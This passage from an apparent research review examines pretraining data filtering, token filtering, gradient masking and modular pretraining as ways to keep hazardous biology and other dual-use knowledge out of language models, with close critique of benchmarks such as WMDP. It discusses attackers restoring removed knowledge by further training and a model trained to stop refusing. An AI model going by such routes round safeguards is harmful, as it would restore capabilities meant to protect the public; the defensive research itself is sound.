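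The classifier with the best test score did not help in the actual filter, so the researchers used the small fine-tuned model alone. They suspect that real web documents differ too much from the synthetic answers in their test. They also suggest that harm in this area is too nuanced to define well in a prompt, and that a classifier learns it better from examples. Either explanation would be a reason for concern about entangled subjects, where hazardous text is even harder to tell from ordinary text.

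To measure the effect of filtering, the researchers pretrained pairs of models, one on filtered text and the other on unfiltered text. They drew the filtered corpus from a larger pool so that both models saw the same number of examples. They describe the models only as medium-sized.

The unfiltered model answered 33.7% of the harmful questions correctly and the filtered model 30.8%. That is a fall of 2.9 percentage points, yet the headline result is a reduction of 33%. The difference arises because the questions have four options, and a model that knows nothing should still score 25%. Chen and colleagues count only accuracy above that level:

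unfiltered model: 33.7 − 25 = 8.7 points above chance

filtered model: 30.8 − 25 = 5.8 points above chance

relative reduction: (8.7 − 5.8) ÷ 8.7 = 2.9 ÷ 8.7 ≈ 33%

Subtracting chance is reasonable, because no filter can be expected to push a model below guessing, but it makes the result sound larger than it was. If a model either knows an answer or guesses at random, the unfiltered model knew about 12% of the answers and the filtered one about 8%. The 33% reduction is also fairly uncertain, because the unfiltered model's lead over guessing was so small. Each accuracy figure has a margin of ±0.4 points. If these are independent standard errors, the reduction is 33%, give or take about six percentage points.

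The researchers also varied the filter's threshold to see how stricter filtering affected useful knowledge. They tracked five abilities: predicting prose, predicting code, mathematics, MMLU as a whole, and the chemistry and biology questions in MMLU. Chemistry and biology suffered most from overly aggressive filtering. Filtering didn't seem to hurt the other four, though mathematics was noisier and came out better at some thresholds and worse at others. At the threshold behind the 33% result, none of the five declined significantly.

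Unlike EleutherAI, Chen and colleagues reported results for the neighbouring sciences separately, at a range of thresholds. They didn't test whether further training would bring the harmful knowledge back, and left that for future work.

### How the two results fit together

The Anthropic result looks much weaker, but part of the difference may come from how strictly each group filtered. EleutherAI's lenient filter, with the threshold at 0.5, removed 28% of the baseline's lead over guessing on multiple choice, which is close to Anthropic's 33%. Its stricter filters removed 40% to 50% of that lead, and nearly all of the lead on the cloze version. The two groups used different corpora and questions, so the similarity could be a coincidence. Still, it suggests that a lenient filter removes perhaps a third of what such tests measure, and that removing more means discarding many documents that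 are probably harmless.

Both groups also worked with models that had relatively little dangerous knowledge to remove. EleutherAI's baseline scored 52.8% on the full WMDP-Bio benchmark, while Llama 3.1 8B, a public model of similar size with far more training, scored 72.4%.

Within those limits, the experiments indicate that developers can keep a broad and fairly distinctive body of facts largely out of models of this size, with little measured loss elsewhere. EleutherAI provides most of the evidence that the facts are largely kept out, and Chen and colleagues provide the better evidence on how much filtering harms neighbouring subjects. Biological risk suited this approach because it has a distinctive vocabulary. The filter could also be crude, because losing the harmless papers it removed hardly affected scores on general tests. The same filter would do much more damage in a subject where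 those papers are the ones a developer most wants the model to learn from.

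## Could the early results overstate how well filtering will work?

Kyle O'Brien led the filtering work in EleutherAI's study. A year later, in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien (2026) worried that the study had been too optimistic, because it focused on what filters can do and not enough on how attackers get around them. The measurements in the 2025 experiments may also overstate how well filtering works, since most of their weaknesses favour it, although the multiple-choice format can make a filter look worse than it is.

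### The filter and the test came from the same papers

EleutherAI drew its blocklist from papers collected for WMDP-Bio, including those the test questions were based on, so the filter was unusually well matched to the test. If the filter caught 98% of the hazardous text on subjects in that collection but only half of the hazardous text on other subjects, the WMDP-Bio score would reflect only the 98%, because the questions cover the same subjects as the collection.

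This probably makes the filter look better than it is, but it's hard to say by how much. WMDP-Bio's developers haven't disclosed which papers they used for which questions. EleutherAI didn't measure recall on the training corpus, because labelling enough of it would have been too difficult. The researchers instead inferred high recall from the fall in WMDP-Bio scores, which can't reveal hazardous text on subjects the benchmark leaves out. Their open-book test isn't an independent check, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote its 1,000 questions from abstracts in the same collection.

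The researchers tuned the classifier very little, to avoid fitting it too closely to the test, and added about 75,000 web documents labelled by Llama 3.3 70B so that its training data would include more than scientific papers. The added documents help the classifier recognise familiar subjects in other kinds of writing, but probably help less with hazardous subjects missing from the collection. EleutherAI acknowledges that a real developer would have to define carefully what knowledge a model may contain, and that it avoided this problem by using WMDP-Bio as its target.

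In one experiment, the shared source probably made filtering look less effective. The researchers tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the model further on the same collection of papers, so their simulated attacker had material that closely matched the test. A real attacker would have to find or write such material.

Chen and colleagues relied on WMDP questions in a different way. They chose their filter based on the trained models' WMDP scores, not on the synthetic documents they had made from the questions. They tried three filters at several thresholds, and the headline 33% reduction comes from one of those thresholds. Choosing a good result from several on the same questions tends to favour lucky results, so a test on new questions might have shown a smaller reduction.

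### The missing virology questions

EleutherAI left virology and medical genetics out of its biology retain score. This was reasonable, because a lower virology score could mean that the filter had removed what it was supposed to remove. But ordinary virology is also where filtering is most likely to remove benign knowledge by accident, so the score may understate that damage.

The remaining biology questions are at high-school and college level, well below what a working scientist needs. The documents that the weak filter removed included a report on why the immune system attacks transplanted lungs, a Wikipedia article on combining antibiotics, and an online question about errors in sequencing the genetic material of single cells. A model trained without thousands of documents like these could still pass a college exam but be noticeably less useful to people who work in medicine or genetics.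 Chen and colleagues also used MMLU exam questions to measure what their models retained in chemistry and biology, so their results have the same limitation.

Small differences in these scores mean little. EleutherAI reports MMLU scores of 44.9% and 45.7% for its unfiltered model in different tables, and that 0.8-point gap is much larger than the weak filter's apparent loss of 0.1 points.

The researchers concede that removing so much text may affect a model in ways that standard benchmarks don't measure. They expect to solve much of the problem by building better classifiers, which they regard as ordinary engineering work. Better classifiers would probably keep the article about oil prices that their filter removed, since it has nothing to do with biological weapons. They seem less likely to help with a virology paper that mixes useful and hazardous passages, because a document-level filter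 can only keep or remove the whole paper.

### Guessing from the answer options

A person who knows no biology can score 46% on WMDP-Bio by always choosing the longest answer. On the full benchmark, EleutherAI's unfiltered model scored only seven points higher than that, and both of its main filtered models scored lower.

Shortcuts like this can hide a filter's success. Suppose a filter removes every relevant fact, but the model has learned that long, careful answers are usually correct. The model could still score 46%, and anyone who expected a model without those facts to score 25% would conclude that the filter had missed many of them.

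To screen out guessable questions, EleutherAI showed three models only the answer options, and they chose correctly between 50% and 55% of the time. One of them, Llama 3.3 70B, is unlikely to have memorised the answers because its training data reportedly ends in December 2023, three months before WMDP came out. The researchers set aside the 405 questions that all three models got right, and the other 868 became the robust multiple-choice version. The scores below come from a separate table in the paper and differ by less than a point from the model card.

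| Filter | All 1,273 questions | 405 guessable questions | 868 remaining questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

Filtering lowered scores by 17 to 24 points on the guessable questions, but by only about nine on the rest. If the guessable questions depended entirely on cues such as length, filtering should have made little difference to them. Some of them probably test knowledge too, because a model that knows biology may recognise the only true statement among four options without seeing the question. The filtered models may also have been worse at spotting the cues because they had read less biology. If knowledge is the main explanation, the robust version leaves out some of the best evidence that the filter worked.

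It doesn't eliminate guessing either, since a question stayed in if even one of the three models got it wrong. The cloze version goes further by never showing the options together. The researchers dropped 197 questions that make sense only when the options are visible, such as those with "all of the above" as an answer, which left 1,076.

The cloze version may have the opposite fault and miss knowledge that a model has. Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model from Google, scored 52.4% on the 868 multiple-choice questions, nine points above EleutherAI's unfiltered model, but both scored about 36% on the cloze version. Llama 3.1 8B scored 72% on the full benchmark and 46% on the cloze questions. A model may recognise the right answer when it sees all four options, yet still assign a higher probability to the text of a wrong one. A cloze score at chance is therefore weaker evidence of ignorance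 than it appears. The filters' real effect is probably between the halving measured by multiple choice and the almost complete removal measured by the cloze version.

### Models with little to forget

EleutherAI did all its pretraining under a $476,000 contract and settled for a fairly weak unfiltered baseline to save computing power for its filtered models. On the 868 robust questions, the baseline scored 18 points above chance, compared with 33 for OLMo 2 7B, another open-weight model of similar size, and 40 for Llama 3.1 8B. Chen and colleagues' unfiltered model scored even closer to chance, less than nine points above it.

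A weak baseline makes any change harder to measure. It may also make filtering look more effective than it would be in a stronger model, which might learn a fact from just the few documents a filter misses.

The early results could also understate how well filtering will work. A weak model may know mostly common facts, while a stronger one would also know rare details, which may be easier to filter out. The two experiments don't show which effect is larger, because each group tested models of only one approximate size and level of training. EleutherAI lists its models' limited ability as one of the study's weaknesses and calls for similar work on larger models.

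### Answering questions and doing laboratory work

WMDP-Bio tests whether a model knows certain facts. EleutherAI notes that it doesn't directly measure whether a model could help someone cause biological harm, which may also require skills such as interpreting images and using software tools. The researchers couldn't easily have tested these skills because they didn't train their models to act as assistants.

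An OpenAI study suggests that a model's knowledge can exceed its practical ability. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained gpt-oss-120b further to see how capable an attacker with millions of dollars to spend on computing could make it in biology. The resulting model answered written questions very well, including questions about tacit knowledge, the know-how that laboratory workers pick up from experience. But it was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in experimental protocols, even though the researchers had added training data for that skill.

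It isn't clear which way this biases the early results. Filtering could matter more than the scores on single questions suggest if a practical task needs many facts together, or less if the task depends mainly on general reasoning.

### OpenAI's negative result

In 2025, O'Brien remarked that the positive findings from EleutherAI and Anthropic were hard to reconcile with OpenAI's negative results. He most likely meant a short comparison of two OpenAI models in the study by Wallace and colleagues. OpenAI had cut several biology-related datasets by about half for gpt-oss, but not for o4-mini, one of its commercial models. The two models performed similarly on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and AIME, a mathematics competition, so if the missing biology data mattered, o4-mini should have done better on biology tests.

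Wallace and colleagues first trained o4-mini to stop refusing, on the same data mixture they had used for gpt-oss, so that refusals wouldn't distort the comparison. The two models then performed about equally well on biology-related benchmarks. The researchers concluded that filtering hadn't had a substantial effect or produced "easy wins".

This is useful evidence about the effect of halving the biology in a corpus, but much weaker evidence about the effect of removing hazardous text. If a fact appears in five documents and a developer discards half of all documents at random, the chance that all five disappear is one in 32. A targeted filter with high recall is designed to remove all five. In the gpt-oss model card, OpenAI also describes a corpus of trillions of tokens with a focus on science, technology, mathematics, coding and general knowledge, so half the biology could still have been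 a large amount.

The two models also weren't a matched pair like those in the 2025 filtering experiments. They differed in more than the amount of biology in their training data, and similar scores in mathematics and general science don't guarantee that they would have been equally good at biology with the same data. If gpt-oss would otherwise have been better at biology, filtering could have reduced its biology ability without leaving a visible gap between the two models.

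OpenAI had separately filtered the gpt-oss corpus for hazardous biosecurity content, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that filter. Other results suggest that plenty of relevant knowledge remained. On a new test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments, gpt-oss significantly outperformed three other open-weight models even before the extra training in biology. After that training, it performed about as well on average as o3, a leading OpenAI model at the time, on tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks. The extra training also taught it to use a web browser better, so not all of this performance came from pretraining.

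Wallace and colleagues point out, more reassuringly, that if cutting biology data by half made no difference, an attacker might not gain much by training gpt-oss on more biology text. The result may therefore mean both that filtering achieved little and that an attacker had little to restore.

### Why Anthropic chose a different safeguard

Anthropic's published experiment was fairly encouraging, but in early 2026 Jerry Wei, who works on misuse safeguards at the company, wrote on X that Anthropic had considered filtering out training data about chemical and biological weapons and decided it wasn't the right fit. He acknowledged that nobody can extract knowledge a model never learned, an advantage few other safeguards offer.

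Jerry Wei's main objection was that effective filtering would probably make models much less useful for science. Removing only text directly related to chemical and biological weapons had relatively small effects on what the models could do in those areas, and broader filtering had mixed results. He thought more research could have improved those results, but that success would probably require removing a very broad range of biology and chemistry. Anthropic wasn't convinced that the reduction in risk would be worth the loss in usefulness.

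He also expected filtering to become less effective as models look up more information themselves. Anthropic preferred its Constitutional Classifiers, which are trained from written rules and screen both users' requests and the model's answers. It could adapt them to different threats and update them when someone found a new jailbreak. He left open the possibility that filtering would suit subjects with little legitimate use, or papers on how developers try to keep AI systems under control.

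Jerry Wei's account of narrow filtering is consistent with Chen and colleagues' result, since their 33% reduction was only 2.9 percentage points. An experiment can show that filtering works in principle even if the effect is too small for a company to rely on. However, Wei gave no figures and said only that very broad filtering was likely to be needed, so his statement is better evidence of Anthropic's judgement than of the method's limits.

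### What O'Brien wanted to know

O'Brien welcomed the statement but thought people should see more evidence before changing their minds about filtering. He asked how much dangerous capabilities had fallen compared with closely related benign knowledge, and whether Anthropic had used a simple word list or a filter with several stages. He also asked whether the tests used textbook questions or practical tasks designed by experts, and whether Anthropic had run these experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones.

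He also asked about the text that replaces what a filter removes. Suppose a filter discards a million biology documents, half of them harmless. The model loses half a million useful biology documents if the developer fills the gap with ordinary web pages, but it may lose very little if the developer uses harmless biology instead. Two companies could therefore use the same filter and reach opposite conclusions about how much it harms the model's knowledge of science. O'Brien said that in his own project, adding general biology had prevented most of the damage to benign knowledge.

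EleutherAI's published scores are consistent with this but don't establish it. The researchers trained models with all four combinations of the blocklist and the classifier across two stages. The two models that had only the blocklist in the final stage both scored 43.2% on MMLU, while the two that had the classifier in that stage scored 43.9% and 44.8%. The classifier let more science through, and the researchers also added approved documents to replace those it removed. Either could explain the difference, and so could chance, since there was only one model for each combination.

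O'Brien cited his own results as a reason for optimism, since the filtered models had fallen nearly to chance on WMDP without a notable loss in MMLU biology. But they fell that far only on the cloze version of WMDP. Their multiple-choice scores remained well above chance, and the biology score left out virology. His results therefore don't resolve Jerry Wei's concern about advanced science. That would require comparing filtered and unfiltered models on the kind of research biologists do.

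O'Brien also suggested a way to preserve some of the useful knowledge that filtering removes. A developer could pretrain one model on filtered text and make two versions of it. Almost everyone would use a general version with limited knowledge of hazardous subjects, which he thought might still be useful up to about the first year of a doctorate. The second version would be trained further on the removed text and offered only to registered users, such as biologists. That training could take some effort, because EleutherAI's filtered models still hadn't caught up with unfiltered ones after 305 million tokens of relevant papers. But a developer would have everything the filter had removed, which in EleutherAI's case was about 35 million web documents in the first stage alone.

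This arrangement works only if the developer controls who gets the second version, and open-weight developers can't rely on classifiers like Anthropic's either. O'Brien argued that people can reasonably disagree about the trade-off for closed models because those models have other safeguards. For open-weight models, a partial reduction in hazardous knowledge may be worth more because few other safeguards will survive once an attacker has the weights.

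By autumn 2026, O'Brien had become more doubtful about relying on filtering even there, because attackers can still train a model on the missing material or include it in a prompt. In 2025 he had given these threats less weight, reasoning that people with the right documents would gain little from a chatbot. He changed his mind because AI agents that run his experiments around the clock help him enormously, even though he already knows how to program. He also thought news coverage had overstated how well the Chinese developer Moonshot had curbed its new Kimi model's hacking ability, since the results on Moonshot's private benchmarks looked weak to him. He expects aggressive filtering to work for a time and then fail as models improve, and wants open-weight developers to start investing heavily in safeguards that can survive further training.

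## Do finer methods separate what document filters cannot?

A document-level filter either keeps or removes a whole document, and researchers have tried two ways around this all-or-nothing choice. Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens and kept the rest of each document. In two projects linked to Anthropic, researchers trained the model on the hazardous text but steered what it learned from that text into a part of the network that the developer can delete afterwards.

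The researchers all measure a model's knowledge mainly by cross-entropy loss, a score for how badly the model predicts text. The less a model knows about medicine, the higher its loss on medical articles. Loss figures are hard to interpret, so the researchers convert them into training compute. If a filtered model predicts medical articles only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a tenth of the compute, the filter has caused a tenfold compute slowdown in medicine.

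### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Labelling whole documents as medical is fairly easy, but there was no large corpus with every word labelled this way, so Rathi and Radford made one with a sparse autoencoder. This tool breaks a model's internal state at each token into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. They used a public autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight Google model. One Claude model described what each feature responds to, and another picked out the medical ones. The researchers then dropped features with unreliable descriptions, which left about 600.

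A token counted as medical if at least two of these features were active on it at four standard deviations above their average. The label then spread to any neighbouring token on which at least one medical feature was active at all, and kept spreading until no more tokens qualified. The second step was included because medical knowledge often comes in phrases, such as "insert the catheter", where only the last word is medical by itself.

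Running a model with nine billion parameters over a whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so Rathi and Radford used these labels to train a much smaller classifier. It needs the words on both sides of a token, because "virus" may refer to virology or computer security, and the word that makes this clear may come later. They trained two small language models, one reading forwards and the other backwards, and fitted a simple classifier to their combined internal states. Its F1 score on web pages was 0.89. The same kind of classifier scored 0.81 when they built it on ModernBERT-Large, the off-the-shelf model that EleutherAI had used.

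The researchers then tried two ways of filtering the labelled tokens. With masking, the model reads medical tokens as context but never learns to predict them. This keeps sentences intact, but the model can still learn something about medical words by using them to predict the words that follow. Removal replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it, but this leaves gaps in the text.

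The labels also show how often medical and non-medical text appear in the same document. Rathi and Radford trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. About 23% of its documents contained no medical tokens, and 37% were more than a tenth medical. The other 40% or so contained a little medical text, which a document-level filter could remove only by discarding mostly harmless pages. A document-level classifier that the researchers built for comparison marked 18% of the documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical.

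To compare token-level and document-level filters, Rathi and Radford varied the threshold of each to remove between 3% and 50% of all tokens. They trained a model with 521 million parameters on each filtered corpus and measured its loss on medical and biology articles. For the same medical loss, the token-level filter consistently gave a lower biology loss. A developer could therefore use it to remove the same amount of medical knowledge as a document-level filter while keeping more biology.

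In the study's largest models, which had 1.8 billion parameters, token removal caused a roughly 7,000-fold compute slowdown in medicine, compared with about 30-fold for document filtering. Both kinds of filter reduced scores on two sets of medical exam questions to around chance. Scores in other sciences and in the humanities held up, although token filtering slightly lowered biology scores.

The two filters differed more when the models wrote free-form answers to health questions. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the model trained on filtered documents listed coughing, sneezing and congestion, along with some nonsense about temperature. The model trained with token removal described a cold as a lack of heat. Claude Sonnet 4 graded the answers and marked the token-filtered model's correct at most a tenth as often as the unfiltered model's.

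Token removal was also the hardest to undo. Rathi and Radford trained the 1.8-billion-parameter models further on medical text until each matched the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as much text as a model that had unlearned medicine through RMU, the masked model three times as much, and the model trained with token removal 13 times as much.

These results are good evidence that a token-level filter can deal with shared documents. They are weaker evidence that it can deal with shared facts, because of how Rathi and Radford measured the damage to biology. They used the same labelling method to delete medical tokens from the biology test articles. Their definition of medicine also covers virology, immunology, human physiology and medical genetics, much of which a biologist would want a model to know. If the filter destroyed a model's knowledge of how antibodies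 work, the test would mostly count that as successful removal of medicine. The biology loss shows that the filter accurately separates medicine from biology as Rathi and Radford define them, but a developer would still have to decide which of the two a shared fact belongs to.

### Training a token filter on poor labels

For a narrow hazardous subject, a public autoencoder may have no suitable features, and few experts could label text by hand. Rathi and Radford therefore tested labels that are easier to produce. They had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whole documents or single sentences, gave each token the label of its document or sentence, and trained the token classifier on those labels.

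This is a crude way to label tokens, since every "the" in a medical article counts as medical. Yet the classifiers were only slightly worse at finding medical tokens than one trained on fine-grained labels. This is probably because "the" appears just as often in other articles, so the classifier learns to ignore it, while "catheter" appears almost only in medical ones. The filters built from these classifiers still worked, though they fell further behind the filter built from fine-grained labels as the models grew.

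In another test, the researchers trained weak classifiers on top of very small language models and used their labels to train stronger ones. The strong token classifier became more accurate than its teacher, but the strong document classifier did consistently worse than its teacher. This is encouraging for entangled subjects, where the first labels are likely to be poor. The test is also more realistic than flipping labels at random, because a weak classifier repeats the same kinds of mistake.

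When Rathi and Radford set all their token classifiers to remove exactly 20% of the corpus, the more accurate ones removed more medical knowledge for the same damage to other knowledge. Filters also worked better when used from the start of training, and one switched on only after 40% of training was about ten times less effective. This fits EleutherAI's finding that its unfiltered model had learned most of its hazardous biology before the final stage of training.

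### Whether a filtered model can learn to refuse

A model that has never learned a hazardous subject might fail to recognise questions about it, which would make it hard to train the model to refuse them. Similarly, earlier research on toxic language found that models trained on smaller amounts of toxic text were worse at identifying it.

Rathi and Radford tested this by training their largest models to refuse common health questions and answer ordinary requests. The model trained with token removal refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, but did not refuse notably more of the other requests. The model trained with token masking refused slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

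The researchers think token removal helps because the model only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Recognising toxic language is harder, since most of the words will also have appeared in harmless sentences in the model's training data.

The same explanation suggests a limit, because if everything medical is equally unfamiliar, the model should struggle to tell one medical subject from another. Rathi and Radford tested this with small models and found that token-filtered ones were much worse at separating neurology papers from infectious disease papers. A developer who filtered out all of virology could probably still train the model to refuse virology questions, but training it to refuse only the dangerous ones and attempt the rest would be much harder.

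### Storing hazardous knowledge where it can be deleted

Suppose a classifier misses one hazardous document in five. If the developer only filters, the model learns from the missed documents as it would from any others. *Beyond Data Filtering* proposes selective gradient masking, which is meant to limit what a model keeps from such documents.

Training adjusts a model by means of gradients, which specify how a small change in each parameter would alter the model's error. Before training begins, the developer reserves a small part of every layer for hazardous knowledge. In the first experiment this was one of 32 attention heads, the units that relate tokens to one another, and 64 of 2,048 hidden units. What happens next depends on how a classifier has labelled the text:

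| Text | Parameters the model uses to predict it | Parameters that learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled hazardous | All | Only the reserved ones |
| Labelled benign | All except the reserved ones | All except the reserved ones |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero, which deletes whatever was stored in them. The model still works because it was trained on the benign text without those parameters.

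The researchers first tried this on a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget domain. They hid the labels of a growing share of the Spanish stories. A filter using the same labels would have left these unlabelled stories in the corpus.

When 1% of the labels were hidden, the model trained with gradient masking ended up almost as bad at Spanish as one trained on perfectly filtered data. Filtering that missed the same 1% left the model noticeably better at Spanish. But gradient masking also made the model slightly worse at English, about as good as the filtered model was after 80% of its training.

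The researchers also calculated how much Spanish leaked into the parameters that remain. They compared the masked model with ordinary models trained on known amounts of Spanish:

leakage = Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs to reach the same Spanish loss ÷ unlabelled Spanish tokens the masked model saw

When the researchers hid a fifth of the Spanish labels, the masked model was trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens but was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000. That is a leakage of about 0.007, whereas a filter that misses the same stories has a leakage of 1 by definition. Leakage stayed below 0.02 when they hid 40% of the labels, and it was lower in larger models, although the largest tested was still tiny.

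### Why unlabelled text settles in the same place

Early in training, the labelled Spanish stories can change only the reserved parameters, so those parameters learn to handle Spanish. The model then relies on them to predict unlabelled Spanish stories too, which gives them large gradients. Each unlabelled story therefore mostly improves the reserved parameters, and the model relies on them even more for the next one. Earlier work called this effect absorption.

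*Beyond Data Filtering* gives some direct evidence for it. The researchers switched off all the masking in a trained model and measured the gradients that individual stories produced. Spanish stories produced much larger gradients than English ones in the reserved parameters, but only slightly smaller gradients in the rest of the network. If gradient size alone determined what a model learns, far more Spanish should have leaked. The researchers suspect that gradient direction also matters, but they didn't test this.

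They also varied both kinds of labelling error. Gradient masking removed more Spanish than filtering did, except when the labels covered every Spanish story, and its advantage was especially large when the labels covered 40% to 80% of them. But it preserved English less well than filtering did at most settings.

Two languages are an easy case, though, because English and Spanish share few words. The researchers also chose at random which stories to leave unlabelled, so each one closely resembled labelled stories. Absorption depends on a resemblance to labelled hazardous text, so it may fail for hazardous papers that look like ordinary research, which are also the ones a classifier is most likely to miss. Harmless virology that closely resembles hazardous virology might also be absorbed into the reserved parameters and deleted with them.

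### Removing biology from Wikipedia

In a second, more realistic experiment in *Beyond Data Filtering*, the researchers trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. Wikipedia's own topic classifier gave each article only one label, so an article on a disease could be labeled medicine and still contain a good deal of biology.

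They compared gradient masking with two filters. The weak filter removed only the biology articles. The strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and earth science, since those were the most likely to contain biology. Gradient masking used the same biology labels as the weak filter. They treated a random tenth of the other articles as labelled benign and the rest as unlabelled.

The table shows the share of training compute that each method effectively wasted. A figure of 95% means an unfiltered model could reach the same loss with 5% of the compute.

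| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and earth science | Culture, geography and history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The negative figures mean the filtered models did better than the unfiltered one on culture, geography and history. The filtered models trained for as long as the unfiltered one, so more of their training went to those subjects.

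The strict filter removed hardly more biology knowledge than the weak filter, and it badly damaged knowledge of the neighbouring sciences. Gradient masking removed more biology knowledge than the strict filter and did less of that damage. The compute slowdown for biology was roughly 20 for the weak filter, 25 for the strict filter and 100 for gradient masking.

The choice between gradient masking and the weak filter is less clear. Throughout training, whenever a masked model and a filtered one had the same loss on the neighbouring sciences, the masked one did worse on biology. But a developer has to choose between finished models, and the finished masked model wasted 38% of the compute in those sciences, compared with 7% for the weak filter. Some of that waste is probably deliberate, because the method is supposed to stop the model learning biology from medical articles. Some may also come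 from the reserved parameters absorbing ordinary medicine. The average loss doesn't distinguish between the two.

Biology removed by gradient masking was about as hard to restore as biology removed by filtering. The masked model and the strictly filtered one each needed 92 million tokens of further biology training to return to the unfiltered model's level, compared with 85 million for the weakly filtered model and only 13 million for one treated with RMU. The masked model had started with slightly worse general knowledge, so the researchers also compared it with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, at the same level of general knowledge. In that comparison, it took about as long to recover as the weakly filtered model, and its biology came back faster at first. The researchers take this as a sign that gradient masking had removed some of the biology only superficially.

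Selective gradient masking therefore helps with useful documents that contain hazardous passages, and with hazardous documents that a classifier misses. How far this carries over to real hazards is uncertain. Biology probably made up a larger share of this corpus than truly hazardous text would of a real one. The models were also too small to test for dangerous capabilities, so the experiments measured only loss.

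The researchers also considered keeping the full model for trusted users alongside a version with the reserved parameters deleted. With the settings used for the table, the full model performed poorly on biology, with 85% of the compute wasted on that subject even before the deletion. Looser restrictions reduced this to 30% but made the deletion less thorough. The wasted compute for biology after deletion was then 88%, below even the weak filter's 95%.

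### A separate module for each subject

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) presents a method meant mainly to produce several versions of a model from one training run. Most of the researchers work at the company AE Studio, which collaborated with Anthropic on the research. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because it produces one model with one fixed set of capabilities. With filtering, a developer that wants one version with advanced virology knowledge for a vetted biosecurity laboratory and another without it for everyone else has to train two models. Modules mainly address this problem, and not the one Rathi and Radford mean when they also call filtering a blunt instrument, which is that it removes knowledge imprecisely.

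The method adds one small module per restricted subject to each layer of the network. The rest of the network forms a shared core. When the model trains on a batch of ordinary text, it uses and updates the core. For a fraction of these batches, it also switches on a random module, so that the core learns to work with or without the modules.

When the model trains on virology text, it uses the core and the virology module together, and the module always learns from the text. In the main experiments, Roland and colleagues let the core learn from half of these batches too, although Anthropic's summary describes the core as frozen during virology training. Training the core on these batches gives the module better general knowledge to build on, but also lets some virology into the core.

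After training, a developer can switch each module on or off. Four modules give 2⁴, or 16, possible versions of the model.

Roland and colleagues report a compute ratio, the share of the unfiltered model's training compute needed to reach the same loss on a subject as the model being tested. A ratio of 1 means that the model matches the unfiltered model on that subject, and a ratio of 0.5 corresponds to a twofold compute slowdown. The researchers want a ratio near 1 for subjects they keep and near 0 for those they remove.

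The first test of the method used children's stories sorted into 48 topics, four of which had their own modules. Topics whose module was on had an average ratio of 0.95, and topics whose module was off had one of 0.77. Training a separate model on each filtered version of the stories gave 0.96 for topics left in and 0.78 for topics removed. So even with perfect labels, a model that had never seen a story on a given topic did as well on it as an unfiltered model trained with 78% of the compute. Most of what helps a model predict a story about aliens can also be learned from stories about other topics.

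### Four dual-use subjects

The next experiment used more realistic text. Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and general scientific papers. They added 40 million tokens from each of four restricted subjects: virology, cyber security, nuclear physics, and code in Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for specialised software. The four subjects together made up 1% of the corpus.

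The modular model closely matched separately filtered models on both the subjects it kept and those it removed. Filtering needed five training runs to produce the five versions compared, whereas the modular model needed only one. An unlearning method also seemed to remove the subjects, but a little further training restored most of the knowledge.

A simpler method did about as well in this comparison. The researchers trained a model without the restricted subjects and then gave it a small add-on, called an adapter, for each subject. A developer who needs only one restricted subject at a time may have little reason to prefer modules. But performance generally fell when the researchers switched on several adapters at once, which didn't happen with modules.

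The modules had a larger advantage when labels were missing. Roland and colleagues removed half of the labels at random and trained models with 400 million parameters. Filtering and adapters both treated the unlabelled text as ordinary and removed very little, with a ratio of 0.85 on the subjects they were meant to remove. The modular model's ratio on those subjects was 0.60, though it did slightly worse than filtering on ordinary text (0.96 against 0.99). The researchers attribute the modules' advantage to absorption, described above, but haven't tested that explanation directly. They also had to make the modules much smaller to get good results. As in the Spanish experiment, the missing labels were a random sample, so the test doesn't cover hazardous text that a classifier overlooks because it seems harmless.

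### Results across model sizes

Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and trained larger models on proportionally more text. Here, the models kept virology and lost the other three subjects. As the filtered models grew, their ratio on the removed subjects fell, while their performance on virology and ordinary text held up. The modular models' results were close to those of the filtered models.

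The researchers suggest that a small model mostly learns general features of language, which it can learn from any text. As models and corpora grow, more of the improvement on a subject comes from knowledge specific to it, which a model that never sees the subject does not learn. If they are right, entanglement through general language skills becomes less of an obstacle in larger models.

The evidence is weakest for the largest models, because Roland and colleagues trained only one of each kind at 2 and 5 billion parameters. The 5-billion-parameter modular model also did unexpectedly well on virology, which they attribute to a change in how they combined gradients during training rather than to the model's size.

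The researchers also measured how well the models resisted an attacker who trains them on the removed subjects. Anthropic writes that getting around the protection became relatively harder and more expensive as the models grew. Part of that trend comes from the test's design, because the simulated attacker always had about half a million tokens per subject. That was roughly a fifth of the text on the subject in the smallest model's full corpus, but only about 0.2% for the largest model. If an attacker could collect more text for larger models, the trend might be much weaker or disappear.

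### What the modules do about shared facts

Roland and colleagues labelled text by its source, so everything in the virology collection went to the virology module, from vaccine research to anything that might help an attacker. The module doesn't separate hazardous virology from harmless virology, but it lets the developer keep facts with both uses available to vaccine researchers while withholding them from the public.

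This addresses the dilemma of shared facts better than either of the other methods, provided the developer can tell which users to trust and keeps control of the model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can switch on every module it contains, so the developer would have to delete the restricted modules before release. Users would then lose the harmless virology too.

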